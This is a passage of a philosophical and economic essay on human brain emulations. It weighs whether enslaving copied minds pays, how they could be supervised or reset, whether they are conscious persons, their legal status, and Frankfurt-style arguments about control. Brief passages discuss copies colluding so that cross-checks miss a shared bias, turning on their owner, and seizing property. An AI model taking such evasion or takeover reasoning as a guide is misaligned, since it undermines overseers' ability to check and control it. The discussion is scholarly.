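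Caplan's test on a few dozen copies deals with only part of this. The company could learn from it how fast she can work in general, but not whether a slow morning on chapter four was due to laziness or a difficult pun.

An owner of copies has an advantage over a galley captain. He can start ten copies of her from the same saved state, give them all chapter four, and compare the results. The pun is equally hard for all ten, so one copy can't blame it for doing worse than the others. But he has to pay for the chapter ten times, and if all ten slack off, he can't detect it by comparing their results.

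Copies that run faster than humans are harder to supervise. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Hanson suggests that a typical office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human. An owner who checked on her once a day would leave her alone for about 2.7 years of her own time. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, compares such copies to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and doubts that slavery worked well in those conditions. The owner could pause the copies while he read their work, but he would lose most of the benefit of their speed. He could put other copies in charge, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers. Hanson also notes that a boss who can't see the work can't easily tell whether his foremen are doing their jobs.

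Hanson never claimed that no copies would be slaves, but he argues in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. Caplan replies in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that the research on motivation covers people who can quit, and that an employer who hurts them loses them. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. He thinks the low output of Soviet and Nazi labour camps proves little, since the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

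The point about quitting weakens Hanson's evidence from modern firms. The bomb example is less convincing, because it is hard to tell how much fear added when the scientists also had stolen American designs and the hope of large rewards.

### Whether employers want docility

Hanson also doubts that docile people make the best workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots and Caplan has cited no research to the contrary. *The Future of Slavery* reports no data on docility among slaves, but in personality research docility is part of a trait called passivity. Passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes a similar point about minds that do nothing but work. Breaks make people more productive,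 and a wandering mind sometimes finds a problem that nobody had noticed.

But averages matter less to an owner who needs only one person. Suppose one person in a thousand is brilliant enough for a job and one in a thousand is docile enough. If the two traits were independent, 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would have both. If docile people were a tenth as likely as the average person to be that brilliant, there would still be 800. The owner would only have to find one of them and get a scan.

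So Hanson needs the stronger claim that docility itself makes people worse at their work, because people who never question orders won't question bad ones. This is plausible for someone running a company but less obvious for someone translating a novel.

### The history of slavery

Hanson reviewed the literature and found that owners relied on pain mostly for simple, visible work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. Slaves in households and skilled trades had more freedom and sometimes earned money, and a few eventually bought their freedom. He takes this as evidence that coercion suits simple work. Caplan instead thinks household slaves got better treatment because owners felt sympathy for people they saw every day, and skilled slaves because owners couldn't tell how much they could produce. If Caplan is right, skilled slaves would lose this protection once owners could find out by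 testing duplicates of them.

Hanson also says that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that this is wrong for the South. He cites work by Jenny Wahl and gives shares from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Ten per cent is closer to the share in the whole United States, where the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among 31 million people. The mistake matters because Hanson argues that no ancient society came close to the one Caplan describes. South Carolina came much closer, although about 43% of its people were free.

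The two also disagree about credit. Hanson wonders why Southern owners didn't turn slavery into a debt that slaves could work off. He suggests that credit markets may have failed or, more plausibly, that full control got more work out of people on plantations. Bradley Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets, and that historians such as Bonnie Martin and John Clegg have studied how these helped owners to buy slaves. If so, the remaining explanation is that coercion was profitable, which fits Caplan's view. That would also weaken Hanson's expectation that better credit markets will discourage owners from enslaving copies.

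Hanson's claim that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies is doubtful too. Bradley Hansen says nobody knows the true figure, and cites Stephen Crawford's finding that as many as 10% of former slaves told black interviewers that their father was white. Owners evidently abused slaves for reasons unrelated to output, and a calculation of profits will not account for such owners.

### When enslaving a copy would pay

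Suppose the translator costs 100 a day to run, in electricity and hardware, and a free copy of her earns 101. An owner who enslaves her pays the running cost instead of the wage, so he gains at most 1, and he has to pay for supervision out of that. More generally, let w be the free wage, c the running cost, s the cost of supervision, and k the proportional change in her output under coercion. If the wage is about what her work is worth, the owner's gain over hiring a free copy is

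(1 + k)w − c − s

If resentment makes her 1% less productive, the gain disappears before he has paid for any supervision, since 0.99 × 101 is 99.99. Checking her by running a duplicate on one task in every hundred would also use up the whole gain.

Hanson expects wages to be this low because anyone who can make more copies will keep making them until a copy earns little more than she costs. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* makes much the same calculation but also suggests a way round it. An owner could punish one copy severely during her training, duplicate her, and only pretend to watch the duplicates. The cost of the punishment would then be divided among many copies.

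Higher wages make slavery more profitable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* Hanson imagines a copy who costs 10 a year to run and could earn 100. Enslaving her would gain an owner 90, minus the cost of supervision. Even if she worked half as well under coercion, the owner would gain 40. Hanson therefore warns that a minimum wage for copies would tempt people to keep slaves on secret computers, and considers it safer to let wages fall.

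He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who says that serfdom had withered away in crowded Europe by 1300, when free workers cost little more than their keep, but grew in Russia in the 16th century, when new land made labour scarce. The economist Evsey Domar conjectured in 1970 that scarce labour leads to serfdom. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested the idea on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found more coercion where there was more land per worker. They describe the earlier historical evidence as mixed. All their villages were in a society that already had serfdom, so the study is better evidence about how harsh serfdom was than about why it began.

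Low wages protect copies from slavery only if Hanson is right about coercion. If terror made the translator 10% more productive, enslaving her would gain her owner about 11 before the cost of supervision, even if her wage were as low as 101.

A free copy's wage may also have to cover the hardware she uses while resting. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the hardware of one who also rests for sixteen. A free translator who wants that rest would therefore have to earn about 300 for a shift that an owner could get for 100 by deleting her afterwards. Hanson expects most free workers to choose the short life. That would remove the slaveholder's advantage, but only because free copies had accepted the same short lives he would have imposed on them.

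### Groups of loyal copies

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes copies who might obey without threats. An operator tests a saved copy for loyalty, using traps like those the administrator set for the translator, and then starts every worker from that file. Each worker is replaced by a fresh one after a short time, so experience has little chance to change its motives. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

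Some people might already agree to be deleted if a copy saved the night before carried on. Someone who thinks that survival is a matter of psychological continuity may see this as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Shulman adds that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

The group's work would also be cheap. Like Salamon, Shulman imagines going back to a copy saved when the mind was at its most productive. He thinks the group's output might increase severalfold if it started from that saved copy for every short task and deleted each working copy afterwards. When wages barely cover the hardware, even a modest advantage could price independent copies out of the market.

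Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, questions whether anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it, like a small file that every copy could share. The copies' values may change as they adapt to different jobs, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. Resetting every copy to one template avoids this but loses what each has learned, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds again. Hanson also thinks evolution has already made people good at loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. He expects contracts and property rights to bring most of the benefits more cheaply.

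Much of this is aimed at Shulman's larger claim that such groups could come to run a country or the world. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one highly trained mind would share values more easily, and that may be enough for an owner. For example, a publisher with many short texts would find a hundred loyal translators very useful, even if they were reset every evening.

His difficulty would be making sure he had chosen the right mind to copy. If he hires a hundred unrelated people, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal, he should expect about one traitor. If he runs a hundred copies of one mind, with the same 1% doubt about it, he will probably have no traitors, but there is a 1% chance that all hundred are traitors, and they would find it easy to act together. Shulman says a force of identical copies could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Such a force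 could presumably also turn on its owner.

### Obedience and intelligence

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that owners wanted two incompatible things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he was writing about machines that learn, but he took his example from slavery. People want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he writes, and he supposes that many a clever Greek slave must have dominated his Roman master. He offers no evidence that this happened often. His argument is also about complete obedience, and many slaveholders made money with much less.

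If a slave disobeys because he wants something else, an owner of copies can look for a mind that wants what he wants and restart it before its wishes change. But the Greek slave could also dominate his master by knowing more, and a loyal slave would still have that advantage. The master asks for advice because he can't work out the answer himself, so he can't fully check it either. Resets work best for short jobs with results that are easy to check, and these tend to be the jobs that need the least intelligence.

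Wiener also worried that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it matters. An off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Small risks also build up quickly. In his first review, Caplan attacks Hanson's hope that free copies would respect human property. If each generation of copies has a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and about a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, the chance for the year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Caplan thinks that copies chosen for docility would pose no serious threat, but the same calculation applies to them with a smaller chance per generation, and nobody knows how small it would be.

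The publishing company depends on its translator in the way Wiener described, because nobody there can read the original. It can run three copies of the translator on the same page and compare the results. This will catch a mistake by one copy, but not a change that all three make, perhaps to flatter a politician they all admire. The company needs a translator with different opinions to catch that, and then it has to decide whether to trust her.

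## Whether a copied mind would be a person

The publishing company has to decide what it may do to its translator, as well as whether to trust her. Deleting her to save electricity is close to killing an employee if she is a person, but more like deleting a spreadsheet if she isn't a moral patient at all.

### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, give a short argument that some machines would deserve the same treatment as people:

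1. If one being deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, a relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. Some possible artificial intelligences do not differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. Therefore some possible artificial intelligences deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings.

Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to accept that two beings could be alike in every way that matters and still deserve different treatment, which would make ethics arbitrary. Schwitzgebel and Garza turn the premise into a challenge called the Difference Test. If the company would never lock a living translator in an office for life but would do this to a copied one, it should be able to name a difference that justifies it. Skin colour and place of birth fail the test, although people have often used them to justify unequal treatment.

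Whether Premise 2 is true depends on which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly. Psychological properties include what a mind can do, such as reasoning, and what it feels, such as pain. Social properties include being someone's parent or a citizen of somewhere. A body or a type of hardware matters only through its effects on these properties. The well-known modern secular moral theories all fit this proposal, since Kantians care most about rationality and utilitarians about pleasure and pain. Some religious views may not, such as the view that God gave human beings a higher status than machines with identical minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza think a god who did so would be morally deficient.

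A copied mind looks like an ideal candidate for personhood, because a copy of a translator, for example, would reason as the original did and make the same jokes. That may be enough for a Kantian, but a utilitarian would also need to know whether the copy feels anything.

However, Schwitzgebel and Garza claim only that some possible machine would have this status, and two of their replies to critics rely on that. If a critic says that computers can't be conscious, they answer that engineers might build a different kind of machine, perhaps with biological parts. If a critic says that machines matter less because anyone can duplicate them, they answer that someone could build a machine as unique and fragile as a human being. Neither reply helps the translator, who runs on an ordinary computer and has several backups, so her defenders have to argue that a computer can be conscious and that being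 easy to duplicate doesn't make her matter less.

### Material, origin and other differences

The most obvious difference is that she runs on silicon. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. They compare discrimination by material to racism, as Bostrom had done in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001). But they add that their principle doesn't imply a digital computer could be conscious. The principle rules out silicon as a reason in itself for treating the translator badly, but someone who thinks silicon can't feel could accept it and still treat her badly.

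Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argue that how a being came to exist doesn't by itself change its moral status. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. The way a being develops can matter indirectly. A child who develops without a brain has a different status from other children, but this is because the child has no mind. The translator began as slices of a dead woman's brain. That origin may affect whether she is still married or can claim the original's royalties, but it doesn't seem to give anyone permission to hurt her.

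Some people might say that a copied mind simply isn't one of us. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply by imagining a society in which some members have artificial brains and nobody, including those members, has noticed. It would be cruel to demote them after an X-ray revealed the difference. The reply works less well for a copy that has never had a place in society, because Schwitzgebel and Garza count social relationships as relevant to moral status. But if a lack of relationships could deprive a copy of moral status, a company could cause that by never letting her meet anyone.

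A copy's moral status may also depend on whether other copies exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, one of which dies ten minutes later. This death seems less tragic than the death of someone unique. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, takes a similar view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge and perspectives, so he finds deleting the last copy of an emulated brain as revolting as killing. He thinks the moral status of copies could differ from ours for practical reasons like this, which don't assume that humans are special.

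This seems right about deletion but not about pain. If the company tortures one of ten copies, the existence of the other nine doesn't reduce that copy's pain. Deletion also becomes worse as the copies diverge, because a copy that has lived for a year has memories that exist nowhere else. And once the clinic can scan brains, it can duplicate its living customers too, although the scan kills them, and this surely doesn't make those customers less important while they are alive.

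Duplication causes problems for equal rights. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million the day before an election, votes a million times and then merges back into one. If every copy is a person, either some persons don't get a vote or someone with enough computers can win any election. A copied mind might therefore have a person's claim not to be hurt or deleted, but not automatically every political right of an ordinary adult.

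The company might also argue that she owes her existence to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. Its owner spends the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it had. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their happy child on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. The couple would never have had him had they known they would have to support him until he was 18, but that doesn't excuse them. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers owe more to the minds they create than to strangers, as parents do. The company's claim is weaker than a parent's in one respect, because the original's life formed the translator's character and skills before the company paid for anything.

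She may also lack a body. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, argues that moral status belongs to a whole being rather than to its mental part, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't. McKeown still thinks that a being without a mind has no moral status, so the body mainly affects what others owe the being. The translator needs electricity instead of food, and she needs something to see. A person who is almost completely paralysed also needs unusual things from other people and is still a person. McKeown warns that as a being becomes less like us, its preferences become harder to understand, and we may wrongly conclude that it has no preferences that matter.

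### Whether the copy would feel anything

None of these differences seems to justify treating the translator as a tool, but a lack of consciousness might. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a machine might have a person's intelligence and self-awareness without any conscious experience, and that philosophers have paid little attention to whether such a being would have moral status. A Kantian could say it would, but most people would probably say that nobody can be cruel to something that feels nothing.

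The philosopher John Searle gave the most famous argument against conscious computers in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass him Chinese characters, and he uses the book to work out which characters to pass back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will take him for a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols by rules, which is all a digital computer does, isn't enough for understanding.

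Searle also imagined a machine that copies a brain, replacing the book with water pipes in which each valve stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man turns the valves in the right order and the right answers come out, but neither he nor the plumbing seems to understand Chinese. Searle argued that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause a mind. Similarly, a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. *We are not living in a simulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about a program that reasons perfectly about high gravity without producing any.

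*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes this objection more precise by distinguishing simulations of a brain from duplicates. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, whereas a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and works by the same causal processes. By this definition, a copied mind on an ordinary server is a simulation even if it meets Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation, because that standard concerns only the rules by which one state follows another. Neuromorphic computers, which have physical parts that behave like neurons, might come closer to duplicating a brain.

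One common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker understands it although no single neuron in their head does. Another reply is that some things survive simulation. A simulated translator produces a real translation, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. Searle's argument works only if consciousness is like wetness rather than translation, and the storm example doesn't show which it is. Aaronson complains that Searle loudly asserts, without support, that the brain has special causal powers.

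Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a more exact reason for doubt. It identifies consciousness with the extent to which a physical system acts on itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, a theorist calculates how much the system's present state determines about its past and future, then repeats the calculation with the system cut in two where the cut makes the least difference. Φ is the difference between the two results. If the system consists of two halves that never affect each other, the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero.

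Each neuron in the cortex affects thousands of others and receives signals back, so Φ should be high there. In an ordinary processor, each transistor affects only a few others, and the chip works through the simulated neurons a few at a time. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore think that a computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and have almost no consciousness. Under this theory, consciousness depends only on the hardware, so the same translator might be conscious on a neuromorphic chip but not on the company's server.

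In 2014 Aaronson showed that, under integrated information theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if the grid did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but many people took the result as a reason to reject the theory. The experimental evidence is mixed. A 2025 study in *Nature*, which supporters of rival theories designed together, confirmed some of the theory's predictions but did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that the theory also predicted.

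Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, such as its heart rate and temperature, to keep it alive, and feelings such as fear are how we experience this regulation. The regulation extends down to individual cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, whereas a computer program doesn't have to do anything to keep existing.

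Seth also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way engineers separate a program from a computer. If he is right, brains may lack the scale separation that copying depends on. Even if the copying succeeded and the translator behaved perfectly, her simulated metabolism would burn no sugar, and on Seth's view she might feel nothing.

Seth presents his view as plausible rather than proven, and it is hard to tell how much weight it deserves because nobody knows which features of life would be necessary for consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a similar position called "biological analogy", which treats differences from living things as a reason for scepticism, or at least caution, without settling which differences matter most. A copied mind closely resembles a living brain if the important feature is the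 organisation of the neurons, but not at all if it is metabolism. Nobody has explained, however, why an emotion such as grief should require metabolism.

An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers applies to all of these doubts. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If consciousness faded along the way, the patient would at some point see only faint traces of colour in a sunset while sincerely insisting that it was as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would probably survive. Schwitzgebel and Garza use a similar replacement to argue for machine rights, but they assume that consciousness survives it, which is what Chalmers tries to prove.

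This is a good argument, but it depends on trusting what people say about their own minds. It also applies better to a brain full of chips than to the translator. The chips send each other physical signals along the same routes as the neurons did, whereas the translator's neurons are numbers that a processor fetches from memory. Tononi could accept that the patient remains conscious and still deny that the translator is conscious.

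Experts who study the question tend to think a copied mind could have subjective experience. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to have it. But Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took the idea seriously.

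### What the copy says about itself

The company could ask the translator whether she is conscious. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, says that asking questions like this would start to give us philosophically relevant information. He adds that reasoning alone won't settle the matter.

Unfortunately, an accurate copy would say yes either way. The original would have said yes, and the copy's answer comes from the same process. In terms of probability, the odds that she is conscious after she says so are

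odds before × P(says yes | conscious) ÷ P(says yes | not conscious)

If an accurate copy would say yes 99% of the time when asked whether it is conscious, whether or not it is, then its answer doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the copy was conscious should still think so after hearing it say yes. If the copy said that it felt nothing, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the scan.

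Her answer and the rest of her behaviour would still be evidence that the copying had worked, which would count against some theories. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that human insight depends on processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, a copy on an ordinary computer should fail at something the original could do. A copy that never failed would be evidence against Penrose's theory but not against those of Searle, Tononi or Seth, which allow a machine to behave like a person without feeling anything.

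Other people's impressions of her aren't much better as evidence. Schwitzgebel once watched ASIMO, a walking robot built by Honda, dance and kick footballs at Disneyland. By the end he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, although he didn't believe it felt anything. People might make the opposite mistake about a copied mind they know only as lines of text.

### What to do about the doubt

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals. The rule, quoted in an article republished by MacSurfer, is to treat an emulation like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Sandberg told Live Science that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, so it is better to be cautious. An experimenter who wouldn't pinch a living mouse's tail for no reason shouldn't do it to an emulated mouse. He suggests giving emulated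 mice virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

The principle requires very little of anyone running today's fly models, but it would require a lot of the publishing company. Many people think it is acceptable to anaesthetise a mouse, experiment on it and kill it before it wakes, but almost nobody thinks this about a human being. If a human emulation deserves the same treatment as a human, the company needs her consent as well as painkillers. Sandberg says that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and that we should assume emulated people have feelings and rights even if we doubt it. He adds that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, and that researchers would have a duty to look after them and might not be allowed to switch them off.

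In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation built from the scans of thousands of volunteers. A company trains, tests and resets her for millions of years of her own time. Bradley and Saad suggest that a reasonable person could give at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to an ordinary human's. These figures are judgments based on how closely an emulation resembles a brain that we know to be conscious, and on how many of the proposed signs of consciousness it would show.

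They argue that harming her needs a justification even if there is only a 1% chance that she has a human being's interests. Nobody would let an airline or a drinks company impose a risk that high on its customers. It would also be wrong to hurt a coma patient who is probably conscious, even if the patient turned out to have felt nothing. If the publishing company mistreats 1,000 copies and there is a 1% chance that they have a human being's interests, the expected number of victims is 10.

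The comparison with an airline isn't exact, because these 1,000 share a single risk, like the hundred copies who might all turn out to be disloyal. There is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that they all do. Some people will think a small chance of disaster is easier to justify than the near certainty of a few deaths among separate passengers, and others will think it is harder.

A more general objection is that this way of reasoning can justify almost anything. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that a spreadsheet program can suffer. If the world runs a trillion spreadsheets, the expected number of victims is 1,000, and it seems that people should make sacrifices to protect them. Philosophers call this fanaticism, because a large enough number of possible victims can make up for any probability, however tiny. The conclusion also depends on whether the chance is one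 in a billion or one in a trillion, which nobody can tell. Too much caution can also harm people. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a passenger who rescues the robot ASIMO from the sea while a human drowns.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. A threshold like this would stop people from worrying about spreadsheets, but a 1% chance is a hundred times higher than Buffon's threshold. Bradley and Saad say only that someone who imposes this risk on an emulation has to justify it, not that expected value should decide everything.

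Disputing the 1% figure itself would be more effective. Someone convinced by Tononi or Seth might put it much lower, and Bradley and Saad argue only briefly for their minimum. But anyone who goes below 1% must be more than 99% sure that copied minds lack such interests, and no theory of consciousness is well enough supported to justify that confidence. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest avoiding the problem by creating only machines whose moral status is clear. For now, this would mean not running human emulations.

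### The law on artificial persons

In the United States, legal persons are either human beings or artificial persons such as corporations. Federal law defines "person" to include every member of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. The original translator was a legal person under this definition, but she has died and her property has gone to her heirs. The copy of her mind is a file on a server and was not born, so it does not meet the definition.

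American courts have been reluctant to extend legal personhood to other beings. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees can't take on legal duties. In 2022 the state's highest court voted five to two against ordering the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The majority said that habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, protects the liberty of human beings. That argument might exclude the copied translator, but the argument about duties wouldn't, because she could sign a contract and answer for breaking it.

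Some states have legislated against new kinds of legal person. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals, several other things and any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. Neither law mentions copies of human brains, and the inclusion of animals and the environment suggests that the legislators were thinking about animal rights and environmental lawsuits.

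The company's lawyer would say that the translator is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, because she is intelligent software that somebody made. Her lawyer could reply that nobody designed her intelligence, and that it is a human's intelligence running on a different machine. Her lawyer could find some support in a 2020 federal definition, which describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The company gives her books to translate, but her other aims come from her own life. This definition doesn't govern the Idaho and Utah laws, though a judge might look to it for guidance.

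The ban on personhood for inanimate objects could also apply to her. The server is inanimate, and a court might decide that she is only a state of the server. Utah's closing phrase fits her badly, because taxonomic domains are categories of living things. A human body with a machine in place of its brain would be harder to classify under any of this wording, since the body, at least, was born alive.

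A court deciding today would probably hold that the Idaho and Utah laws denying personhood cover copied minds. They are software, and a judge could call them human only by broadening a term that the law has always tied to birth. But the laws leave room for other protections. Torturing a dog is a crime even though dogs aren't legal persons, and either state could make it a crime to torture a copied mind without repealing anything. Copied minds would still have no right to stop working or to own the files they run from.

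## Whether being controllable makes a mind less of a person

The publishing company's lawyer has another argument against calling the translator a person, and it would apply even if she were conscious. People govern themselves, he might say, whereas anyone with the administrator's password can decide what she will choose. In steps:

1. Persons govern themselves, which means that they choose by reasons and values of their own.
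2. Someone with access to a copied mind can fix its choices without giving it reasons.
3. A being whose choices someone else can fix does not govern itself.
4. Therefore a copied mind is not a person.

Whether premise 2 is true depends partly on engineering, and it may be false of the first copied minds but true of later ones. Suppose the administrator has learned how to change her mind about a novel.

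A post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities makes a related argument about Crimbot, a robot that has committed a crime. Crimbot's program determined what it did, and any copy of the program would do the same in the same circumstances, so we might as well punish all the copies in advance. The post treats human beings differently because nobody designed them, and because the position of a single molecule in a human brain may determine whether a neuron fires. The translator falls somewhere in between, because nobody designed her mind but it is now a finite list of numbers that a computer updates by rules.

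If the copying worked, though, those rules also describe how the original's brain behaved. Nobody could control the original's choices because nobody had precise enough instruments. If a laboratory built a device that could do to living brains what the administrator can do to the file, premise 3 implies that everyone within range would stop governing themselves, and so stop being a person, before anyone switched it on, which is very hard to believe.

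### Control that nobody uses

Philosophers have examined premise 3 most closely in debates about moral responsibility, which makes someone deserve praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects common excuses such as "I had no choice" with the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise.

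Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and if Jones is going to decide against it, Black will change the decision with a threat, with hypnosis or by directly manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

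Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose the translator is working on a memoir that contains a cruel joke about the author's former wife, and the company wants the joke softened. A monitoring program will edit her brain if she is about to translate it faithfully. She softens the joke on her own because the literal version wouldn't be funny in English, so the program never acts. She is responsible for the change, and any complaint from the author should go to her.

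Frankfurt concludes that people have an excuse only if they acted *only because* they couldn't have done otherwise. The same reasoning seems to apply to self-government. If governing yourself means choosing by your own reasons, it depends on where your choice came from, and hers came from her sense of humour. Leaving her subject to the program's control may still wrong her, but that bears more on whether she is a slave than on whether she is a person.

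It would be different if she knew about the program and softened the joke out of fear. Frankfurt describes one man who panics at a threat and acts because of it, and another who notices the same threat but acts entirely on a decision he had already made. Only the first man has an excuse. It may be hard for anyone, including the frightened translator, to tell which man she resembles.

Critics have asked how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch beforehand. If the twitch guarantees the decision, the example seems to assume that Jones's choices are already settled, and some philosophers think this alone would remove his responsibility. If it doesn't, Jones could still surprise Black. An operator can predict the translator's decision more reliably by running a duplicate of her a minute ahead, with the same inputs and the same simulated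 noise. She will then make the same decision as the duplicate. But to leave one copy alone, the company has to start another, use her as an instrument and presumably delete her.

The exact prediction works only if the translator's choices follow from her state, her inputs and the noise. Someone who thinks responsibility is impossible under those conditions will say she was never responsible, with or without the monitoring program. That objection is to determinism rather than to control. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control.

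Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, rejects all examples like Frankfurt's. They need a mechanism that could make someone perform an action she can't avoid, and Alvarez argues that nothing could do this, given what it means to act. This wouldn't help the company's lawyer, because if Alvarez is right, an operator who intervenes may move the translator's fingers but can't make her perform an unavoidable action. Premise 2 would then be in doubt instead.

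Frankfurt's test also gives an odd result when the administrator starts the translator sixty times and keeps a copy that agrees to translate the vile novel. Nobody has altered that copy. She may have agreed because the conversation happened to remind her of an unpaid bill, which is a reason of her own. The company could be almost sure that some copy would agree, but it got its way by choosing which copies would go on existing. The copy it kept governed herself as much as anyone does in a five-minute conversation.

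### Control used once

*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) describes a student called Beth, whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friends for her studies. When persuasion fails, he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school. Beth is surprised that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays at home.

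The translator would be in a similar position if the administrator made literary prizes matter more to her on Monday night. On Tuesday she would think the novel over, remember that it might win one, and accept. To her, this might feel like any other change of mind.

Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, uses an example like this against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. It is the first of four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons:

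1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he thinks about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill her. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time. Years later, this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in the same way when he was too young to resist.
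4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe and came to reason in the same way.

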